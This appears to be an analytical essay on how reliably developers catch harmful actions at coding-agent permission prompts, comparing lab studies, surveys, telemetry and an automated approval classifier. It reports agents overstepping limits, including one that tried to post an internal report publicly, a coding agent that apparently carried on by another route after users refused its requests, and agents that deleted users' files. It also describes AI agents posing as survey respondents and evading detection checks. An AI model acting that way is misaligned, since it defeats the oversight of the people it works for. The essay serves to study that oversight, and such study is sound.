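Adding targets to a study changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a simulated screening task to counter the prevalence effect. In one experiment, participants found more of the targets but also raised almost three times as many false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from harmless images did not improve. An approval study in which half the prompts are harmful may make participants similarly suspicious, and its catch rate would then be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

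### One harmful action in 3,000

The share of real permission prompts that are harmful is unknown, so suppose it is 1 in 3,000. In Yan's study, the share was 7 in 18 for people who reviewed every action, more than 1,000 times as high. At the assumed rate, a developer who sees 60 prompts a day would see one harmful action every 50 working days on average. The chance of seeing one on any given day would be 2%, and the chance of seeing none in 50 days would be 37%.

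A session of 18 prompts at this prevalence would have a 0.6% chance of containing a harmful action. Collecting 100 decisions about harmful actions would take 300,000 prompts. The people who reviewed every action in Yan's study averaged 8 seconds per prompt, and at that pace 300,000 prompts would take about 670 hours to answer.

Prevalence also changes the best threshold. In the formula for that threshold, (1 − p)/p is about 1.6 in Yan's study and 2,999 here. For the same threshold to remain best, the ratio of the loss from a harmful action to the loss from a false block would have to be about 1,900 times as large as in Yan's study. Real losses can be that much larger than a participant's, since participants often lose nothing. If the losses stayed the same and d′ were 1.8, the best threshold would rise by about 4.2 standard deviations, and an approver who used it would catch almost no harmful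 actions.

People don't adjust nearly that far. The radiologists still caught 70% of cancers at a prevalence of 1%. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose by 14 percentage points as prevalence fell from 10% to 1%. If it rose by another 14 points with every further tenfold fall, people would miss about 51% of targets at a prevalence of 1 in 3,000. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and the effect may level off. Evans and colleagues thought the difference between 0.3% and 1% was unlikely to matter.

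### What experience teaches

Approvers may also get better with practice. Someone who has seen thousands of an agent's requests knows what a normal one looks like and may spot an odd one immediately. If so, short studies, especially of beginners, would understate the catch rate of experienced users.

Records of real use offer some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to a blog summary, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and become better at noticing when something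 was wrong.

These figures have the same weakness as the testers' gradient, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. Users may also interrupt an agent because it is slow or has misunderstood the task, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a harmful action.

Experience helps most when harmful actions look unusual, and it can be a disadvantage when they look familiar. The most-missed command in the browser game was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the user's own project. Developers type commands like this all the time. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the history above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. They missed the three attacks hidden behind familiar script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran outside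 code.

Learning also requires feedback. Developers soon notice when they wrongly block a command, because the work stops, but they may never find out that they approved the theft of an access token, and would then remember that approval as correct. Radiologists get more feedback than most approvers, and those in the hospital study had 5 to 30 years of experience, but they still missed 30% of the inserted cancers.

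Approvers also learn how rare harmful actions are, which could explain the testers' decline without any loss of attention. After n harmless prompts and no harmful ones, the chance that the next prompt is harmful is 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule of succession, or 1 in 7 after five prompts and 1 in 52 after 50. Assume a d′ of 1.8 and that the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same. An approver who caught 17% of harmful actions after five prompts and then adjusted perfectly to the new estimate would catch less than 2% after 50. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell only to about 5%. That adjustment would still be a mistake for an approver guarding a live database if a single miss did enough damage.

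### What a longer session can reproduce

A laboratory session of three or four hours can reproduce ordinary fatigue if participants do demanding work between prompts, and a vigilance decrement if they have to watch the agent continuously. Researchers would need to record performance on the coding task to distinguish general tiredness from a change only in how participants respond to prompts.

Short studies can also measure habituation within a day. In the scanner experiment, attention to a warning fell over four viewings in a single session. Measuring habituation that lasts overnight requires participants to come back, but five half-hour visits were enough to show it. Keeping people for several weeks is harder. Vance and colleagues offered course credit and up to $40, and still lost nearly a quarter of their participants.

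A longer session cannot reproduce months in which nothing goes wrong. A participant answering a prompt every 8 seconds could get through 3,000 in under seven hours, but that would be 50 days' worth of prompts with no other work in between. Any decline could then be due to exhaustion or extreme habituation instead of the rarity of harmful actions. Each participant would also provide only one decision about a harmful action.

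Even if researchers plant only one harmful action per person, after a few dozen harmless prompts, participants still lack a regular user's expectation that the next prompt will be harmless. They may also expect something unusual to happen before the study ends. To measure what regular users catch, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in those users' normal work, rarely enough that they still expect each prompt to be harmless.

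## Who takes part and who really approves

Researchers who plant harmful actions in ordinary work still have to choose whose work to use. A catch rate is an average over the people in a study, who may know more or less than a product's real approvers. Some participants may also be people who would normally have turned permission prompts off.

### A senior engineer in a stranger's repository

Researchers often describe participants by their programming experience, but approvers draw on at least three kinds of knowledge. Programming skill lets them work out what a command does, knowledge of the project helps them judge whether its effect is acceptable in that project, and experience with agents helps them recognise an unusual request. A sample can match real users on one of these and differ from them on the other two.

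Suppose an engineer with 20 years' experience supervises an agent in somebody else's repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The agent asks to run "git reset --hard", which discards changes not yet saved to the history. The engineer knows what the command does, but only the owner knows that yesterday's work isn't in the history yet. The agent then asks to upload the code to a server. The engineer can't tell from the server's short name whether it holds the team's private copy or a public one.

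Anthropic had the same problem with auto mode's classifier, and strengthened it mainly by giving it more context. The classifier now receives the repository's current state before such a reset, and checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. In a retest on attacks that Apollo Research had withheld, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. People may gain less from context than a classifier does, but the result suggests that a competent judge who doesn't know the project will miss some harm.

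Participants who are new to a project will probably have a lower d′ than its owner when the harm depends on context, but project knowledge hardly matters for a command that wipes a disk. The newcomers' catch rate could still be higher if unfamiliarity makes them deny more requests. Owners may also approve a script because they recognise its name.

None of the three permission-prompt studies compared owners with strangers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by recruiting developers in pairs and having each supervise an agent in their own repository and in their partner's. They would change only the displayed text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's study, so nobody's work would be at risk.

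Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also treats expertise as specific to a task. For about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a model rated the user's expertise from the transcript. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify the right bookkeeping rules and notice when the script breaks one.

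Sessions with novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. These figures don't show which users catch harmful actions, because a session can succeed even if the user approves everything. The expertise rating also took into account whether the user corrected the agent, so a link between expertise and catching mistakes would partly result from how expertise was rated.

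The same analysis suggests that a study of professional developers leaves out a growing group of approvers. Software jobs were the largest occupational group, but management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest growing outside software.

### Programming skill and silent defects

In the study of silent coding defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, success rose with participants' self-rated Python skill (correlation 0.34, p = 0.041). Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers, compared with 23 intermediates. The beginners made about 12 attempts in total, so one more resolved defect would have raised their rate to 25%. Even if every attempt counts as independent, the 40-point gap between beginners and advanced programmers has a margin of error of about 33 points.

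The group results show roughly how much a mismatch in skill could matter. The expected overall success rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of real users. If 10% of real users were beginners, 40% intermediate and 50% advanced, they would resolve about 46% of the defects, compared with 39% in the study. With 50% beginners and 10% advanced, the figure would be about 30%. Even these large changes in the mix move the result by less than ten points, while success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

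Reweighting a sample can't make up for groups missing from it. In one study, participants were aged 19 to 35 and had to be able to work without prescription glasses because they wore eye-tracking glasses. The results therefore provide little evidence about engineers with decades of experience.

Experience with agents had no detectable association with success (p > 0.48), and people who often delegated multi-step tasks were no more thorough than others. That p-value implies a correlation of at most about 0.12 in this sample, but with only 36 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4. Agent experience might therefore matter as much as programming skill. It might also help more at a permission prompt than in a review of finished code, because a prompt is easier to judge if you know what an agent normally requests.

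### Careful reviewers who approve without a close look

Participants selected for their careful habits may still not approve actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected services.

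Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful code reviewers could have much lower or somewhat higher odds of approving this way. Inspecting *diffs*, line-by-line displays of what has changed, was more informative than care in general. Developers who did this reported looking more closely at four of the seven action types, including destructive commands.

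The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported approving at least one type this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. If these answers are accurate, recruiting people who have high-stakes jobs or know the risks would not by itself raise a study's catch rate.

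The answers may not be accurate. Someone who tends to agree with everything could report safety-critical work, knowledge of incidents and frequent approval even if the three were unrelated. The association with knowledge of incidents remained after the researchers excluded 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven action types, which makes this explanation less likely. Approving a familiar test command without reading it closely is also reasonable, so catch rates can't be calculated from these percentages.

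The survey suggests that recruitment deserves at least as much attention as the choice of task. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation was either measurement error or individual developers treating activities differently.

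### Students, freelancers and company developers

Students are easier to recruit than company developers, and security researchers have tried to find out whether the two groups behave alike. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) studied how 20 computer science students stored users' passwords. According to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), students who had not been reminded about security said afterwards that they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working on a commercial product.

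A later field study by Naiakshina's group, which the same paper summarises, casts some doubt on that explanation. Freelance developers also ignored secure storage unless someone prompted them, and had a wider range of misconceptions about it than the students. Company developers, however, may work under different rules and have colleagues who check their code. *A Meta-Research Agenda for Recruitment and Study Design for Developer Studies* (Smith, Danilova and Naiakshina, 2022) still listed as an open question whether students can stand in for company developers.

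This evidence applies only loosely to permission prompts, because forgetting to add a protection that nobody mentioned differs from accepting a dangerous command shown on the screen. Students and freelancers could be equally likely to forget to protect passwords but differ greatly in how well they recognise a harmful command.

Recruiting through a platform for professionals doesn't guarantee skill either. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) compared 706 participants from six recruitment platforms. All six groups reported extensive experience with software development and security, but people who want paid work have a reason to exaggerate. Kaur and colleagues recommended the freelance platform Upwork for practical coding studies, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), with a screening survey, for larger ones. More recent evidence suggests MTurk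 is a poor choice.

### From 583 submissions to 203

Some participants answer carelessly, take part twice or are bots. The survey of 203 developers began with 583 submissions, 492 through social media and referrals and 91 through Prolific. Participants could earn $6 for a valid response.

| Screening step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules: 43 duplicates, 38 incomplete, 27 failed attention checks, 5 self-declared bots or language models, 9 others | 122 | 461 |
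| Completion time | 251 | 210 |
| Researchers' reading of 38 suspicious responses | 7 | 203 |

One of the last seven contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The researchers kept 87% of the Prolific submissions but only 25% of those from social media and referrals.

The researchers removed more responses for short completion times than for any other reason, all from social media and referrals. Completion times from those sources fell into a fast group and a slow group. The researchers set the minimum at 13 minutes, roughly where a response was equally likely to belong to either group, so they probably excluded some genuine developers who answered quickly.

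Excluding participants who respond too quickly can remove the behaviour that an approval study is meant to measure. Suppose 70% of participants read the prompts and catch 60% of harmful actions, while the other 30% click through and catch 5%. The overall catch rate is 43.5%, but excluding the fast group raises it to 60%. Some of the fast participants may be careless only because they are in a study, while others may approve just as quickly at work. Researchers can judge carelessness more safely from something other than the prompts, such as nonsensical answers in a questionnaire.

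Minimum completion times can also miss people who use AI to answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded what respondents copied and pasted during a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Those who appeared to be using a language model took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else.

### Respondents that are not people

Estimates of AI use vary widely between recruitment platforms and depend on what researchers count. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues looked for agents that complete a whole survey, using tests such as typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. Xu and Malkin looked for any sign that a language model had helped with written answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*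 (2026) covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and used an automated check for agents.

| | What counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for agents | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected language-model help | 8% | 83.7% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Detected agents | No platform except MTurk above 1% | 11–16% |

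Zhang and colleagues also gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. Prolific's failure rate of 6.0% was not significantly different, and the other five platforms ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%. Counting every attempt to copy or paste gives a much higher figure. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste. People copy text for many reasons, so this is a weak sign of AI use.

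The ten-platform study found that differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than agents did. Its lead author works for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, and so has an interest in the result. However, Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific is consistent with the finding. MTurk matters less now because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

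Approval studies may be more attractive targets than short surveys because they pay more. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that passed all four tests it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, so it would have lost money at the $1 that Zhang and colleagues paid participants, but at the same cost it would make a profit on the $10 that Yan paid. Cheaper agents exist, although they are easier to detect. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent set-ups on a survey, 40 times each. Three ran on a local computer and cost nothing except electricity. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all.

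The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their timing, clicks or ratings did. This is a problem for approval studies, which record mainly clicks. Researchers could ask participants to explain one or two decisions in writing, but this would not always expose an agent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance when agents imitated a whole respondent, though the agents still left traces in their behaviour. The two results are compatible because Rilla and colleagues compared group averages, which can differ clearly even when individual answers are hard to classify.

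Fake participants can raise or lower the measured catch rate. If real people catch 50% of harmful actions and a tenth of the sample is software that approves everything, the measured rate falls to 45%. If that tenth is instead AI agents that read each prompt and catch 90%, the rate rises to 54%. If such agents made up 41% of the sample, the share that failed the tests on MTurk, the rate would be about 66%. A study meant to compare people with an automated reviewer would then be partly comparing two AI systems.

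### Users who have switched the prompts off

Approval studies ask every participant to approve or reject actions, but many users of real products skip some or all of these decisions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an *allow-rule*, a standing permission for certain shell commands. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. In total, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

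The 25% is a share of sessions, not of users. People who run many sessions contribute more to the figure, and the same person may use bypass mode on one project and approve actions on another.

A study that includes people who would normally use bypass mode can understate or overstate the catch rate of those who still see prompts, depending on who the bypass users are. Suppose a quarter of participants would normally use bypass mode and catch 5% of harmful actions in the study, while the rest catch 20%. The study would report about 16%, which understates the real approvers' rate of 20%. But the bypass users may be skilled engineers who run agents on disposable machines. If they catch 40% and the others catch 10%, the study would report 17.5%, which overstates the real approvers' rate of 10%.

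The survey of developers somewhat supports the idea that the less careful approvers leave. In 48 of 77 comparisons between activities and action types, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. These developers may also be more likely to use bypass mode, but the survey did not ask about allow-rules and relied on self-reports.

Allow-rules also change which prompts the remaining approvers see. A developer who has allowed all Python commands no longer sees prompts for routine scripts, so habituation may build up more slowly. That developer also gets no chance to stop a harmful script, and the catch rate excludes such scripts because nobody saw them. A study that gives participants a fresh installation removes these rules and may show them many prompts they would never see at work.

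### Approvers after the change of default

Automated review has changed the group again. Claude Code's default changed in August, and on 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic was to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations.

Users who had already set a different default kept it, so a growing share of those who still approve every action have deliberately chosen to do so. They may be unusually cautious, work under an employer's rules or distrust the classifier. Some may be following Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Any of these groups may differ from testers whom a vendor assigned to a standard set of prompts.

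People in auto mode still make some decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had at least one block, so users in most sessions had no blocked action to consider.

Requests that follow a block are much more likely to be harmful than ordinary prompts. Take the earlier assumption that one action in 3,000 is harmful, let the classifier block 89% of harmful actions, as in the tester study, and suppose it also blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. The share of blocked actions that are harmful is:

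(0.89 × 1/3,000) / (0.89 × 1/3,000 + 0.005 × 2,999/3,000) ≈ 5.6%

That is about one in 18. If the agent passed a representative sample of these actions to the user, prevalence would be more than 150 times as high as before. Users should be more careful because they would see few prompts and know that the classifier had flagged the action. But about 17 of every 18 prompts would be false alarms, so they might learn to overrule the classifier.

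The kind of harm would change too. Dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, as it did with 116 of the 1,053 in the tester study, would run without a prompt. Users would mainly judge actions that the classifier had recognised as suspicious, and the 13.6% catch rate for ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of how well they would judge these actions.

Even before the new default, the group of approvers was changing too quickly for most studies to track. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which would be about 26 points over a six-month study. Researchers should report the dates, product version and permission mode they tested, and ask participants which mode and allow-rules they normally use. Readers could then recalculate the catch rate for the types of users who still see prompts, provided the sample included enough of them.

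## What records of real use show, and how they compare with laboratory results

Companies that make agents already have records of the kind of approvers researchers struggle to recruit. *Telemetry*, the records a product keeps of its use, covers people working on their own projects, with the permission settings they chose, for as long as they normally work. According to Anthropic, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, more than 100 times the length of a session in Yan's study. Nobody recruited these users or pays them to take part, and they have something of their own to lose. Telemetry also avoids most of the reactivity, because users may know that the company collects data, but they have no researcher to please and little reason to suspect that a prompt is a test.

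Telemetry does not show which actions were harmful, whereas researchers in an approval study always know. For example, an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A log of that request would contain little more than a command and an address. To judge whether approving it would be a mistake, an analyst would need to know what was in the report and who was allowed to read it.

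### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If it calculated both figures the same way, the share of prompts that users denied fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either figure.

Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer actions that warranted refusal. Anthropic reported in its study of agent autonomy that, among its own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The spread of allow-rules should have lowered the approval rate, because these rules remove prompts that users would have approved, so some other change must have outweighed that effect.

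Even an exact approval rate does not show what share of harmful actions users catch. Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts and deny 300, for an approval rate of 97%, and ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful. The 300 denials could include all ten harmful actions or none.

| Harmful actions denied | Legitimate actions denied | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 300 of 9,990 | 0% | 3.00% |
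| 5 of 10 | 295 of 9,990 | 50% | 2.95% |
| 10 of 10 | 290 of 9,990 | 100% | 2.90% |

The approval rate fixes the false-block rate to within a tenth of a percentage point and leaves the catch rate anywhere between 0 and 100%. With A for the approval rate, p for prevalence, C for the catch rate and F for the false-block rate, the share of prompts denied is:

1 − A = pC + (1 − p)F

Solving for the catch rate gives C = [(1 − A) − (1 − p)F] / p. When one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, dividing by p multiplies any error in the numerator by 1,000, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-block rate changes the calculated catch rate by about ten percentage points. An approval rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate only if harmful prompts outnumber denials. If 600 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, 300 denials could stop at most half of them, but ordinary coding presumably involves far fewer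 harmful prompts.

Laboratory results can narrow the range of possible catch rates in real use if people discriminate equally well in both settings. A false-block rate of 3% and a d′ of 1.8, about the figure for Yan's participants, imply a catch rate of about 47%. Anthropic's testers, who had a catch rate of 13.6%, would have a d′ of about 0.8 if they blocked legitimate commands as often as real users do. But many real denials have nothing to do with danger, as when a developer refuses a harmless command because another approach would be quicker. If only a third of the blocked legitimate actions had looked dangerous, the false-block rate to use in the first calculation would be 1%, and the implied catch rate would drop to about 30%.

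Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many users approve them without reading them. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse a proposal. But rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, so users who read everything carefully could also reject 39% of plans and only 3% of commands. The difference makes it unlikely that users are afraid to say no, but it is weak evidence that they don't read the commands.

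### Finding the harmful actions

Calculating a catch rate from telemetry requires finding the harmful prompts and seeing how users answered them. Anthropic's privacy constraints prevented its researchers from reading the sessions in the autonomy study, so they had a model classify the agent's actions. A few classification errors can badly distort the catch rate when harmful actions are rare, though they would matter little for most other purposes.

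Suppose a model grades the same 10,000 prompts, identifies all ten harmful actions, and mislabels 1% of the legitimate ones as harmful. It would label about 110 actions as harmful, of which about 100 are legitimate. If users had denied five of the ten harmful actions and three of the 100 mislabelled ones, the calculated catch rate would be 8 in 110, or 7%, although the true rate was 50%. To avoid this error, the grader would have to tell harmful actions from legitimate ones more accurately than most of the users it was grading.

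Anthropic had the same shortage of examples when it tested the auto-mode classifier. It checked how often the classifier blocked legitimate work using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and found a rate of 0.4%, with a sampling margin of about 0.1 percentage points. But it had only 52 examples of real overstepping by the agent. The classifier missed 17% of them, with a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 27%. Anthropic says the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

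The 52 examples would also give a misleading estimate of how often people catch harmful actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include harmful actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed. Suppose employees deny four of ten harmful actions, and two of the six they approve are flagged later. The set then contains six actions, four of them denied, which gives a catch rate of 67% when the true rate is 40%.

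Records of real use can also contain tests. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the model that classified the actions could not distinguish real work from evaluations, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests. It also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the estimate that 73% of actions involved a person is an upper bound.

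### Harm under manual and automatic approval

Researchers can also count the harm that got through, instead of looking for the harmful prompts. Anthropic did this for Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, where 0 was a fully reversible local change (such as overwriting a scratch file), 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company (such as leaking all its source code). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

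Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level that Anthropic tested. These sessions came from real users with real work at risk, so the comparison is a useful complement to the study of paid testers.

However, the two results don't fit together very well. In the tester study, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, but among the flagged sessions the ratio was only 2.6. If agents attempted serious harm equally often in both kinds of session, and the classifier missed 11% of it, as in the tester study, then people missed about 29% and caught 71%. If the classifier instead missed 17%, as it did among the employees' examples, people caught about 55%. Both rates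 are far above the testers' 13.6%. The assumption of equal attempts is doubtful, but these sessions give little support to the idea that real approvers catch as little as the testers did.

The assumption is doubtful mainly because auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users chose their mode. A developer in charge of a live database had good reason to keep approving actions by hand, and only someone with access to such a system can cause damage of severity 7. Manual sessions may therefore have offered more chances for serious harm. But people may also have used auto mode for long, unattended jobs, which give an agent more time to do damage.

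Flagging also makes the two rates hard to compare, because 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic publishes neither the share of sessions flagged nor the number graded, so readers cannot rule this out or calculate a margin of error. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis.

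The grading itself may have favoured auto mode. A grading model that judges harm much as the classifier does would tend to miss the same harmful actions. The explicitness scale also raises the same question as the airport call in Yan's study. A user may not have asked for a database change but may have read the approval prompt, understood it and wanted the change. The grader could count that change as unrequested harm, although the user made no mistake in approving it.

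Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no one was asked to approve. Under manual approval, a broad allow-rule lets commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Part of the gap between the two modes could therefore come from allow-rules rather than people's decisions.

The change of default on 14 August offers a fairer comparison, because it applied to the Pro, Max and Team plans but not yet to Enterprise customers. Researchers could measure serious harm per 1,000 sessions in both groups before and after that date, and see whether it fell further in the group with the new default. Most people in that group who switched would have done so because of the default rather than by choice, so their reasons for preferring a mode would affect the comparison much less.

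### Interruptions by experienced users

An approval rate also leaves out users who let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Automatic approval and interruptions both become more common with experience. Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to monitoring the work.

The rise in interruptions could be mostly a side effect of the rise in automatic approval. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by denying a request, but those who have turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose users interrupted 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% of other turns, whatever their experience, and turns were spread evenly across sessions. Doubling the share of sessions with automatic approval from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic recorded changes of about this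 size in both automatic approval and interruptions, so the rise could have happened without users becoming more watchful. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without automatic approval would show how much of the rise needs another explanation.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. A model sorted 500,000 of them by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others interrupted because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). A few of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the published categories don't separate them.

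An interruption may also come too late. A user who sees a deletion command scroll past and presses the stop key may already have lost files that denying the command beforehand would have saved. Anthropic argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That is reasonable for work the user can undo, such as edits to code under version control, but stopping the agent cannot reverse the leak of a password.

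### Interviews and reports of lost files

Asking users about their decisions can reveal reasons that telemetry doesn't record. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the computer's C drive. This person questions deletion requests and prefers to carry out justified ones personally. Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing how they nearly abandoned review with three hours left to deliver a piece of work.

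In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. If users do pay more attention to riskier requests, the catch rate for one kind of action may not predict the rate for another very well, and a user who approves 97% of prompts could still be reading the risky ones carefully.

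These are percentages of people, but safety depends on how each prompt is handled. If a fifth of users approve by default and each of them answers four times as many prompts as everyone else, half of all prompts go to people who don't read them. Respondents may also overrate themselves. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Interviews and surveys also can't count the harmful actions that people approved without learning they were harmful.

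One interview also exposes a gap in the catch rate. A practitioner refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after which it stopped asking but continued the task. The practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often try another approach after a denial, and that approach may be acceptable. But if an agent causes the same harm, such as deleting files, through a command that needs no approval, telemetry would still record a successful denial.

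Public complaints provide evidence of harm that was not prevented. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software faults. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

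Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. Some cases fall into both groups. A study that measures only how users answer prompts would miss most of the failures in this collection.

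The report counts can't be turned into rates, because people post about a wiped drive but rarely file a fault report when they denied a bad command and nothing happened. The collection therefore records failures but few of the cases where a user caught the problem. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, which may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. Harm that is easy to notice is also likely to be overrepresented. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, and security researchers reported the cases that the affected user never noticed. Password thefts that go unnoticed probably make up a much larger share of real cases than of reported ones.

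### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in use

Nobody has published a comparison of the same approvers, prompts and harmful actions in a laboratory and in ordinary use. Research on browser warnings comes fairly close. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used telemetry on more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome, most of them from May and June 2013. Some were full-page warnings that the browser could not verify a website's identity, the kind that appeared last in the bank study by Schechter and colleagues. Two earlier laboratory studies, one by Sunshine and colleagues and one by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, had tested a slightly older Firefox version of this warning.

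| Identity warning | Setting | Continued to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 3, Sunshine and colleagues | Laboratory | 55% at a bank, 60% at a library |
| Firefox 3.5, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | Laboratory | 80% at a bank |
| Firefox in 2013 | Ordinary use | 33.0% |
| Chrome in 2013 | Ordinary use | 70.2% |

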